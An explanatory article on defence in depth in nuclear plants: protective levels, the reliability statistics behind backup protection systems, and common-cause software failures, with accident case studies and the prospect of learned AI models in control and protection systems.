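# Defence in depth in nuclear plants when AI systems control safety functions

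## What protective layers does a nuclear plant have?

Defence in depth protects a nuclear plant with successive independent layers, so that if one fails, the next still prevents or limits harm. The layers include solid barriers, pumps, trained staff, emergency plans, and instrumentation and control (I&C), the electronics and software that run the plant and shut it down. I&C consists of sensors, logic and actuators, and controls when much of the other equipment operates. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be used in I&C as a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. How much a mistake by such a program would matter depends on which layer it is in and what other protection backs it up.

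### Heat after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. In the most common type, the pressurised water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel in the core to steam generators. The heat boils a separate supply of water there, called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. To stop the chain reaction, the plant drops neutron-absorbing control rods into the core, which takes seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

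A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay. La Radioactivité's *The embers of fission* puts this decay heat at 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier power one second after shutdown and about 1.5 per cent after an hour. In a reactor that supplies 900 megawatts of electricity, decay heat one second after shutdown is 190 megawatts, enough to bring half a tonne of cold water to the boil every second. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* states that the level falls to roughly 1 per cent within the first day and then declines much more slowly.

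Decay heat destroyed the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, whose instruments showed the valve closed, cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

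A plant must therefore do more than shut down safely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists three fundamental safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, cooling the fuel, and confining radioactive material. The cooling function also covers used fuel in storage.

### Barriers and levels

Four physical barriers normally separate the radioactive material from the public. The first is the fuel, whose hard ceramic pellets hold most of that material. The second is the cladding, a thin metal tube that encloses the pellets. The third is the coolant system boundary around the core, meaning the reactor vessel and its pipes. The fourth is the containment, a gas-tight building or shell that surrounds the coolant system boundary.

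Early designers relied heavily on such barriers. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an international group of safety advisers, explains that barriers alone give too little assurance because they need protection themselves. A single loss of cooling can endanger all four in turn, since overheated fuel bursts its cladding, then melts, and can then threaten the vessel and the containment. The IAEA lists five levels of defence, which consist of the equipment, procedures and people that keep the barriers intact or limit the harm if they fail.

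| Level | Objective | Main means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and maintenance, normal control systems |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limiting and protection systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling, emergency procedures |
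| 4 | Control more severe conditions, including a melting core | Additional equipment, accident management by the staff |
| 5 | Limit the radiation harm from a large release | Emergency response on and off the site |

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is not fixed. If several safety systems fail but the core has not melted, the IAEA's 2024 guidance allows the accident to be placed at either level. Under the same guidance, the levels should be independent "to the extent reasonably practicable", especially Levels 3 and 4, which implies that complete independence is out of reach. In the 1996 report, the IAEA advisers wrote that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant without one of them. The scheme was first drawn up for large reactors. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), by the same advisory group, keeps all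 five levels for small modular reactors but allows the measures at each level to vary with the design.

Two kinds of I&C system perform most of the plant's automatic actions. The control system works continuously to keep the plant within its normal range, matching reactor power to feedwater flow and turbine demand. The protection system plays no part in normal operation. It compares measurements with fixed limits, and trips the reactor or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. It therefore serves two levels of defence, because the same cabinets can send both the trip that ends a Level 2 disturbance and the signal that starts a Level 3 safety system.

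### A loss of feedwater, level by level

On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all its feedwater, in an event that involved most of these layers within half an hour. Level 1 was already weak. Both main feedwater pumps had had control problems since April, according to the NRC training manual chapter *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008). Staff restarted the plant without finding the cause, with extra instruments on the pumps.

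At 1:35 in the morning the first main pump ran too fast and tripped. At Level 2, the control system inserted control rods to lower reactor power to match the reduced flow. Power had fallen to about 80 per cent when the pressure in the coolant system crossed its limit. The protection system then tripped the reactor, thirty seconds after the pump had stopped, and up to then the layers had worked as designed.

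Seconds later, after a low-level signal that lasted about three seconds, the valves on both main steam lines closed. The second main pump, which ran on that steam, slowed down and within about five minutes delivered nothing. This is the situation for which a plant has auxiliary feedwater, an emergency supply that belongs to Level 3. Davis-Besse had two auxiliary pumps, and both failed:

- An operator, trying to start the supply a little early, pressed the wrong two buttons. The logic treated this as a burst steam line at both steam generators and, as designed, shut off the water to both.
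- The two pumps then tripped on overspeed, thirteen seconds apart.
- The shift supervisor corrected the button error within a minute, but the two valves that had closed would not reopen, either automatically or from the control room.

The NRC classes each of these as a common-mode failure, meaning that both halves of the system fail in the same way. By then the coolant was heating up by about 2°C a minute.

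That left the crew to restore the water supply. Equipment operators ran to locked rooms three floors down to free the pumps and valves by hand. The assistant shift supervisor went to connect a small electric startup pump, which needed no steam. He took about four minutes to do a job that had taken colleagues 15 to 20 minutes in practice. The pump began to deliver water at 1:51, the auxiliary pumps followed within four minutes, and the coolant temperature peaked at about 311°C, about 23 degrees above normal for a reactor that has just tripped.

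The crew could also have cooled the core by feed and bleed, which means pumping water straight into the coolant system and letting it out through open valves. This would have deliberately opened one of the four barriers and spilled radioactive water into the containment, which shows why barriers and levels need separate names. The plant's procedure called for feed and bleed once both steam generators had boiled dry, as they had by about 1:49. The shift supervisor knew that the cleanup would take days, and he waited for the pumps instead.

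The rods dropped at Davis-Besse that night, so the plant did not need a diverse backup, a second means of performing a safety function that does not use the technology of the main protection system. In a safety evaluation for plants built by Westinghouse, the NRC gives a loss of feedwater as an example of an event that becomes dangerous if the trip fails. Under the *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, every pressurised water reactor must have equipment, diverse from the trip system, that starts auxiliary feedwater and stops the turbine. Reactors from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse must also have a second, diverse way to release the rods. Diversity is required from the output of the sensors to the last device that switches the equipment on, but not in the pumps. A diverse start signal would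 therefore not have helped at Davis-Besse, where the pumps and valves themselves had failed.

### Redundancy, separation, independence and diversity

Redundancy means having more channels than the function needs, often identical ones. The Davis-Besse plant had redundancy in its two auxiliary pumps. The pumps were also physically separated, in different rooms with a watertight door between them, so a fire or flood in one room would probably not affect the other. But the plant lacked diversity, which means performing the same function in different ways so that one fault is unlikely to defeat both. Both pumps used steam turbines with the same kind of overspeed trip, and both delivered water through the same kind of valve.

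According to the IAEA advisers, separation guards against hazards such as fire, while diversity guards against mistakes in design, manufacture and maintenance, which identical machines share even when they are kept apart. In its glossary, the IAEA gives the example of a trip that responds to both a pressure limit and a temperature limit, and it also counts the use of different manufacturers or design teams as diversity.

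Independence is the broadest of the four terms. Two channels or layers are independent if the failure of one neither causes the failure of the other nor makes it more likely. This is hard to arrange. At Davis-Besse, the electric startup pump was diverse from the two identical auxiliary pumps but not separate from them. It stood in the same room as one of them, and its pipes, which were not built to withstand an earthquake, ran through both auxiliary pump rooms. A burst pipe could therefore have disabled the emergency supply. To remove that danger, the plant had closed the startup pump's valves and pulled its fuses five months before the event. This protected the independence of the auxiliary pumps, but operators could no longer start the diverse pump from the control room with a single switch.

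Countries use terms such as "separation" differently, and the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, found that regulators often define them vaguely or inconsistently. Under separation, it lists physical separation, electrical isolation, functional independence and independence of communication. Independence of communication matters most for digital equipment, because a bad message can travel between rooms even when a fire cannot.

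Protection systems combine redundant channels by voting. In the common two-out-of-four arrangement, four channels measure the same quantity, and the system acts when any two report that it has crossed the limit. A false alarm from one channel therefore cannot shut the plant down, and the remaining two channels can still trigger a needed shutdown if two stay silent. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing while the other three keep working. Training slides published by ATE Central describe a plant with four steam generators where the motor-driven auxiliary pumps start when two of the four level sensors on any one generator read below 38 per cent.

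In theory, voting makes a missed signal much less likely. Suppose each channel has a probability *p* of failing to signal when it should. The vote fails only if at least three of the four channels fail together, which has a probability of 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴. If *p* is one in a hundred, the result is about four in a million. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently.

### Automation, autonomy and the place of AI

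The automatic systems at Davis-Besse all followed rules that engineers had written in advance, including the rule that cut off the water when the operator pressed the wrong buttons. The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) call this automation in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They define it as a system acting on a specific task according to predefined, prescriptive rules, and their example is the reactor protection system. They define autonomy as a set of intelligence-based capabilities that let a system respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

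AI and autonomy overlap but are not the same. The regulators note that many AI tools only assist human decisions, and that a system might be autonomous without any AI. A system could also combine AI with conventional control. For example, a learned model could estimate a temperature that no sensor can measure directly, and a conventional circuit could compare the estimate with a fixed limit. The circuit's rule would still be prescriptive, but its input would come from a trained model.

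An AI component, the part of a larger system that contains a learned model, could in principle sit at any of the five levels. Existing work is closest to Level 1. It includes monitoring the condition of equipment and deciding when to maintain it, and the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* traces it back several decades. Even at Level 1, an error can affect other levels. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe a model that recommends less turbine maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut the reactor down, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

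At Level 2, a learned model could diagnose faults or adjust feedwater and power as part of the control system. At Level 3, it could decide when to trip the reactor or start emergency cooling. At Level 4, it could advise the staff. The Davis-Besse operators, for instance, had no reliable way to tell that the steam generators were dry, and a model might have inferred it from other readings. The plant's safety display would also have shown it, but both of its channels were out of order. At Level 5, a model could forecast where a release will spread.

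The three regulators classify uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. An AI tool that helps to design or maintain a safety system can do serious harm, but engineers have time to check its output. When AI is used in control and protection algorithms, the plant may have to respond before anyone can check the output. The regulators conclude that either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to make up for its failure.

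A single component can also serve more than one level of defence. A model that corrects faulty sensor readings could supply both the control system and the protection system, and one wrong estimate would then cause errors in both. The regulators see a similar risk across sites, because several reactors that use the same AI system could fail from a common cause.

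## Why require a second layer when the first almost never fails?

A second protection system costs money, needs maintenance and can shut a reactor down when nothing is wrong. Britain built one anyway at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. In June 1989 the MP Malcolm Bruce asked the government whether it was advisable to rely solely on computers for the plant's safety. The minister Michael Spicer replied that computers would run the primary protection system, which was meant to cover every fault, and that a secondary system would work without computers (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1989).

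A second system is needed because serious accidents must be extremely rare, and engineers cannot show by testing that one complex system would keep them that rare. Two systems together can make accidents that rare, but only if they fail independently. Every reliability figure also leaves out whatever the analysts did not model.

### How rare a serious accident must be

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets two levels for a site's total frequency of accidents that would kill 100 or more people, either immediately or eventually. A frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year is unacceptable. Below 1 in 10 million a year, inspectors should stop seeking improvements. Whatever the frequency, British law requires the operator to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

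Engineers convert such a frequency into a target for a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails to act when the plant needs it. The accident frequency is the number of demands per year multiplied by the pfd. If a plant needs one emergency shutdown a year and every missed shutdown leads to an accident of this size, the pfd must be at most 10⁻⁵ (one failure in 100,000 demands) to be tolerable at all, and at most 10⁻⁷ to reach the lower level. In a real plant most missed shutdowns would do far less harm because other layers would act, but a designer who wants to remove those layers cannot count on them.

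Real targets are in the same range or lower. According to the regulator STUK, Finnish rules required the emergency shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives a required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷ for the protection of Sizewell B. The figure for the UK EPR, a later design that EDF and AREVA proposed for Britain, was 10⁻⁹.

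### How many tests would prove it

Suppose that engineers submit *n* demands to a system, chosen at random in the proportions they expect in real operation, and that it passes them all. If its true pfd were *p*, its chance of passing one test would be 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing all of them would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a pfd of *p* or worse with confidence 1 − α, the engineers need enough tests to bring that chance down to α:

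(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*, so

*n* ≈ ln(1/α) / *p*

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is very nearly 3, so the number of tests is about 3 divided by the pfd.

| pfd to support | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% figure at one test a minute |
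| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 57 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that software with a pfd worse than the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the pfd is low enough, which would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before testing. The test sequence must also contain no failures. If a reactor protection system fails a test, engineers normally take it offline, fix it and begin a new sequence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability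 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

For the UK EPR, EDF and AREVA offered 5,000 tests on the real protection equipment, with 50,000 on a simulator as a possible research activity. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator still expected 50,000. By the formula, 5,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence and 50,000 support 10⁻⁴, both far short of 10⁻⁹.

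A civil engineer can often get by with fewer tests, because a bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a lighter one. But software can handle two nearly identical inputs correctly and fail on a third that lies between them. Learned models have the same weakness. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) illustrates a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, with two defects that the tests miss because they lie between the test cases.

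Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, a typical target for aircraft. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also tried a shortcut in which testers repair each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

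Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. Supporting an expected life of a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free running, unless the observer has strong grounds for trusting the program from the start.

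They then asked what those grounds could be. A good record for the development method helps little, because even after ten successes in ten projects, an observer who began with no opinion should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails. A mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the plant wrongly. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind, but they judged that it would not be enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines, which assumed a pfd no better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software and so implied a need for separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

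Neither paper proves that 10⁻⁷ is out of reach for every system. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money for testing. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception that matters for reactors. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a system that receives one a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, could reach their target if testing took an average of 16 days to produce the first failure. They doubted that many real systems received inputs so rarely and could be tested so quickly.

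A protection system rarely faces demands, but a realistic test of one has to run through a changing plant condition that may last for minutes, and on real equipment this happens in real time. Simulation can remove much of the delay. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes research that estimates reliability from software running on simulated hardware, which would allow very many tests at once. Test time may therefore stop being the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini expected that doubts would then be about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

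The formula holds only if no test influences another and the testers detect every failure. The 61508 Association (2024), a British functional safety group, also lists these two conditions. Salako and Zhao worked out what happens when the conditions break down, for example because the tests are all too easy or the checking program passes wrong answers. In the extreme case, where the first result determines all the others, a system with a pfd slightly worse than 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten billion.

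Even a small suspicion that test results are linked changes the conclusion. Salako and Zhao modelled cautious assessors who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of this. Their confidence rose with the first successes, peaked and then fell towards zero, because an unbroken run of passes looked more and more like the product of a bad test. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor's confidence does not fall in this way if they are 70 per cent sure that a protection system contains no faults. That belief is easier to justify for simple circuits and short programs than for large ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold it about a large neural network.

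### When two figures multiply

Sizewell B's primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) explains that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of error, so the system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its target was 10⁻⁴. Either system can shut the reactor down alone. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷.

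The saving in evidence is enormous. At 95 per cent confidence, the two separate targets take 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free tests, against 30 million for a single system with a pfd of 10⁻⁷. But the multiplication is only valid under independence. The general rule is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose system A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ and system B has a pfd of 10⁻³. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with probability 10⁻⁷. If B instead fails in a tenth of the cases where A fails, the joint probability is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. That is a hundred times higher, although neither system's own pfd has changed.

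Two systems can reach this figure without sharing any parts. In a simple example, one demand in a hundred is hard and the rest are easy. On hard demands, A fails once in a hundred times and B once in ten, independently of each other. Neither fails on easy demands. Over all demands, A's pfd is still 10⁻⁴ and B's is still 10⁻³, but they fail together on one demand in 100,000. This is because a failure of A is evidence that the demand was hard, and B is also more likely to fail on hard demands. Littlewood and Rushby say this variation in difficulty is why separately developed systems cannot be expected to fail independently. A shared component or design mistake would make joint failures even more likely, and engineers often allow for such common causes with a single fraction, in the beta-factor model.

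Testing also cannot establish whether two highly reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered program versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁷. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent even though joint failures were about 1,000 times more likely than they believed. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would require the same impossibly long test that the second version was meant to make unnecessary.

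The case for independence must therefore rest mainly on engineering: different technology, different measurements, separate rooms and power supplies, and no shared data. None of these yields an exact number, which weakens the claim of 10⁻⁷ for a pair of systems, but the second system is still useful. In the example above, B fails in a tenth of the cases where A fails. That is a poor result for a backup, yet the pair misses only one demand in 100,000, compared with ten for A alone.

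Littlewood and Rushby showed that assessors can still multiply two probabilities if B is so simple that it may contain no faults. Whether B has a fault is fixed once its design is finished, and does not depend on which demand arrives. So if assessors knew A's probability of failure on demand and the probability that B is imperfect, they could multiply the two to get an upper bound on the probability that both fail. If A's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³ and there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵, even in the worst case where an imperfect B fails whenever A does. But assessors do not know either number exactly, and their errors about one may be linked to their errors about the other.

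### Conditions outside the calculation

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors operating at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the external power supply, and the diesel generators started as intended. Some fifty minutes later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site. The first four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea, and the plant was designed for a wave of about 6 metres.

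The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled nearly all the diesel generators, the switchboards that distributed their power, and the seawater pumps that carried heat away. At Reactors 1 and 2 it also flooded the batteries that ran the instruments and controls, so the operators could no longer read the water level over the fuel. The cores of Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted in the days that followed. The automatic shutdown had worked, so a lower probability of failure on demand for that system would not have prevented the meltdowns.

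A risk model can understate the chance that a single event will disable two safety systems. If each of two diesel generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the model treats those failures as independent, the probability of losing both is 1 in 10,000. In a flood that covers both generators, that probability is close to one. The 1 in 10,000 figure may fairly reflect worn parts and maintenance errors, but testing the generators more often in dry rooms cannot correct it for floods.

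Fukushima also shows that counting layers is a poor way to judge protection. The plant had several means of supplying power and cooling, but one wave disabled most of them because they stood on low ground or needed seawater. More generators in the same basements would have flooded too. The only diesel generator that stayed in use was an air-cooled machine on higher ground at Reactor 6, and the staff used it to keep Reactors 5 and 6 cool. In its draft principles, ONR now asks operators to study conditions beyond those the design allows for, including "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly larger hazard causes a sudden loss of protection.

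In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but it treated the result as hypothetical and ordered further study. Other industries have also set the limit of credible accidents too low. When a fault released helium inside the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2008, the flow was about ten times the "maximum credible" value in the earlier risk analysis, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026).

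### What a long record of success shows

A plant owner might argue that experience is better evidence than any calculation. If a protection system has worked for forty years, its backup has never been needed and looks like a waste.

A reactor that needs one automatic shutdown a year meets 40 demands in forty years. By the testing formula, forty successes in a row support, at 95 per cent confidence, a pfd of about 0.07, or one failure in 13 demands. A fleet of 400 identical plants with the same record would have met 16,000 demands, enough to support a pfd of about 2 in 10,000. That is good evidence, but the figure is still about 2,000 times higher than 10⁻⁷.

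The demands in such a record are mostly common ones, such as a turbine that stops or a pump that fails. A shutdown after a large pipe break, or after an earthquake combined with a loss of power, may not appear at all. Years of normal operation add nothing to the record of a protection system that acts only when a limit is crossed, because it has not had to act. If the owner changes the software or retrains a model, part of the record belongs to a system that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that only another long run without failures can rule this out. They also mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

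Operating experience is stronger evidence when demands are frequent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats each airline flight as one demand, and notes that the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. A new aircraft type can start with a small fleet and enough evidence for its first six months, and each trouble-free period then helps justify flying a larger fleet in the next. This reasoning suits a reactor's control system, which runs continuously, much better than its protection system, which is rarely called on. A learned model that adjusts feedwater could build up a convincing record in normal conditions within a few years, but one that decides when to start emergency cooling would need simulated demands in place of real ones to do the same.

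### What better data could change

Two different arguments for the second layer have now appeared, and they respond differently to evidence. One is that nobody has enough data to show that the first layer is as good as its designers hope. The other is that the plant may meet conditions that the designers left out. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, separates the two in a formula:

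P(accident) = P(accident, if the argument is sound) × P(argument sound) + P(accident, if the argument is flawed) × P(argument flawed)

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving airliners. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10 per cent are much worse than anyone thought, at 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then runs a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight, almost all of it from the second group. Reducing the first group's probability from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would barely change that risk.

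A second claim that holds even when the first is wrong does lower the total risk. If, for some separate reason, the bad models still had an accident probability of only 10⁻⁴, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Strigini calls these backup claims and argues that regulators are right to want them even when the main claim, taken at face value, makes them unnecessary. He was discussing arguments, not equipment, but an independent protective layer is one of the best ways to make such a claim true. He says the benefit is greatest at the start of a system's life and shrinks as the system operates safely for longer.

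More data can weaken the argument from limited evidence. Suppose a vendor ran a learned model through 30 million simulated shutdown demands, mixed in the proportions expected at a real plant, with a reliable check of each response, and found no failures. That would strongly support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷ for the kinds of demand the simulator produced, and an owner could fairly say that limited evidence was now a much weaker reason for a second layer.

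The same result would barely weaken the argument from unknown hazards. A simulator that never floods the equipment rooms gives no information about a flood, however many times it runs. Research into hazards can reduce the number of omissions, as TEPCO's calculation might have done, but nobody can show that none remain. ONR's draft reflects this in its treatment of the largest releases of radioactive material. Unless a sequence of events leading to such a release is physically impossible, the operator has to show both that its frequency is extremely low and that there are suitable safety measures across Levels 1 to 4 of defence in depth.

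## How does one software fault defeat several redundant channels?

Two-out-of-four voting makes a missed shutdown very unlikely only if the channels fail independently, but the channels of a digital protection system often run copies of one program, so a mistake in the program is present in all of them. They also respond to the same plant at the same moment, so the mistake can make them all fail at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes two or more channels or layers fail. Worn latches, voltage surges and network traffic have also caused such failures.

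### From a hidden mistake to a missed shutdown

An invented example shows the steps:

1. A programmer stores the rate at which coolant pressure is falling in a space that holds whole numbers only up to 255.
2. Reviewers and testers miss the mistake, because no test involves a rate above 200. It is now a latent defect, a mistake that stays hidden until particular conditions trigger it.
3. The plant's staff load the program into all four channels.
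4. For years every disturbance stays below 255, and all four channels work.
5. A large pipe breaks, and the rate reaches 260. The stored number wraps round to 4, much as a mileage counter returns to zero after its highest reading.
6. Four is far below the trip limit, so no channel signals. The vote needs two signals and gets none.

Voting gives no protection here because it overrides a channel whose output differs from the others, and all four channels produce the same output. Hardware checks also find nothing, because no part is broken.

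Four relays from one factory normally wear at different rates and fail on different days. If each relay fails about once in ten years and technicians test all of them every month, a failed relay goes unnoticed for half a month on average. The chance that a particular second relay fails in that time is about 0.4 per cent. Monthly tests give no such protection against the software defect in the example, because it has been in every channel since installation and tests that repeat ordinary conditions don't reveal it.

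A software fault defeats redundant channels only if they share it and something triggers it in all of them at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, lists three conditions that can make redundant digital equipment vulnerable: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies or interactions.

### What the channels share

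Code is the most obvious thing that channels share, but a mistake can enter earlier, in the specification. If engineers specify the wrong trip limit, a program that follows the specification will be wrong in every channel, and a second team working from the same document will repeat the error. Channels may also share a platform, meaning the processor, the operating system and the tools that turn source code into a running program. Even unrelated programs can share a trigger for failure, such as the date. When the United States changed its daylight-saving dates in 2007, the NRC's *Information Notice 2007-08* (2007) warned all the agency's licensees that systems relying on the time might be vulnerable.

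Bad sensor data can cause logic to act wrongly even when its code contains no mistake. SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a review by Sweden's two regulators, describes a restart of the Forsmark 2 reactor in which one neutron detector short-circuited and gave its maximum reading, 500 per cent. This raised the average of the detectors enough to switch the system from low-power to full-power monitoring, and the low-power monitoring could no longer start safety actions.

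Networks, displays and power supplies connect otherwise separate channels. Maintenance also connects them, because the same technicians follow the same procedure on each one. A software update spreads a mistake especially efficiently because every copy is exact. Updating one channel at a time helps only if the new fault becomes apparent before the last channel is updated. Four channels running copies of one learned model would be exposed in the same way.

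### The beta-factor model

Safety analysts often represent all these causes with one number, β (beta), the fraction of a channel's failures that strike every channel at once. If each channel has a pfd of *p*, the shared part is β*p* and the independent part is (1 − β)*p*. Two-out-of-four voting fails if the shared cause occurs or if at least three channels fail independently, so for small *p*

P(system fails) ≈ β*p* + 4[(1 − β)*p*]³

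With *p* = 10⁻³ and no shared failures, the result is 4 × 10⁻⁹. With 5 per cent of failures shared, the first term is 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the second is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The system is more than 10,000 times as likely to fail as it would be with no shared failures.

The table shows the effect of adding channels when any two signals are enough to trip the reactor. In the last column, each channel's hardware fails independently with a pfd of 10⁻³, and all channels share a software defect that some condition triggers once in 10,000 demands.

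| Channels | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared | One defect in every copy, pfd 10⁻⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

Adding a fifth channel makes almost no difference once the channels share a cause of failure. When 5 per cent of failures are shared, four channels are 20 times better than one, compared with 250,000 times if they were fully independent. In this example, the shared fraction, β, would have to fall below about four in a million before independent failures mattered more than shared ones.

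When channels run identical programs on identical inputs, every software failure affects all of them, so β for the software alone is 1. The overall β is smaller only because it also counts hardware failures, not all of which are shared. In the last column, software accounts for about 9 per cent of each channel's failures.

The 5 per cent figure is illustrative. For pumps and valves, analysts can estimate β from records of past failures. Dorman (2022) told the NRC's commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failures confidently. The agency's staff did trust bounding values, which are deliberately pessimistic. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, but in real events it may disable only some.

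### Trip breakers at Salem, 1983

The best-known precedent, at Salem 1 in New Jersey, involved no software. Power reached the equipment that held up the control rods through two circuit breakers in series, and opening either one would drop the rods. On 22 February 1983, during a startup at 20 per cent power, the water level in a steam generator fell to its trip limit and neither breaker opened. Operators had seen the level dropping and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the investigation concentrated on the manual trip and missed the breaker failure. Three days later, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor, or about 30 according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

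The automatic signal had reached both breakers and cut the power to each one's undervoltage attachment, a latch that should then have released and opened the breaker, but both latches stuck. In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) told the commissioners that the staff had found the main cause to be excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had carried out no programme of preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed, so both latches wore from the same neglect.

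Earlier failures at Salem and four other plants had given warning of the problem. In each case a single breaker had stuck, but the second could still stop the reactor. After one such failure at Salem 2 in January 1983, staff cleaned and lubricated the latches at Salem 1 as well, but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. Both Salem 1 breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together.

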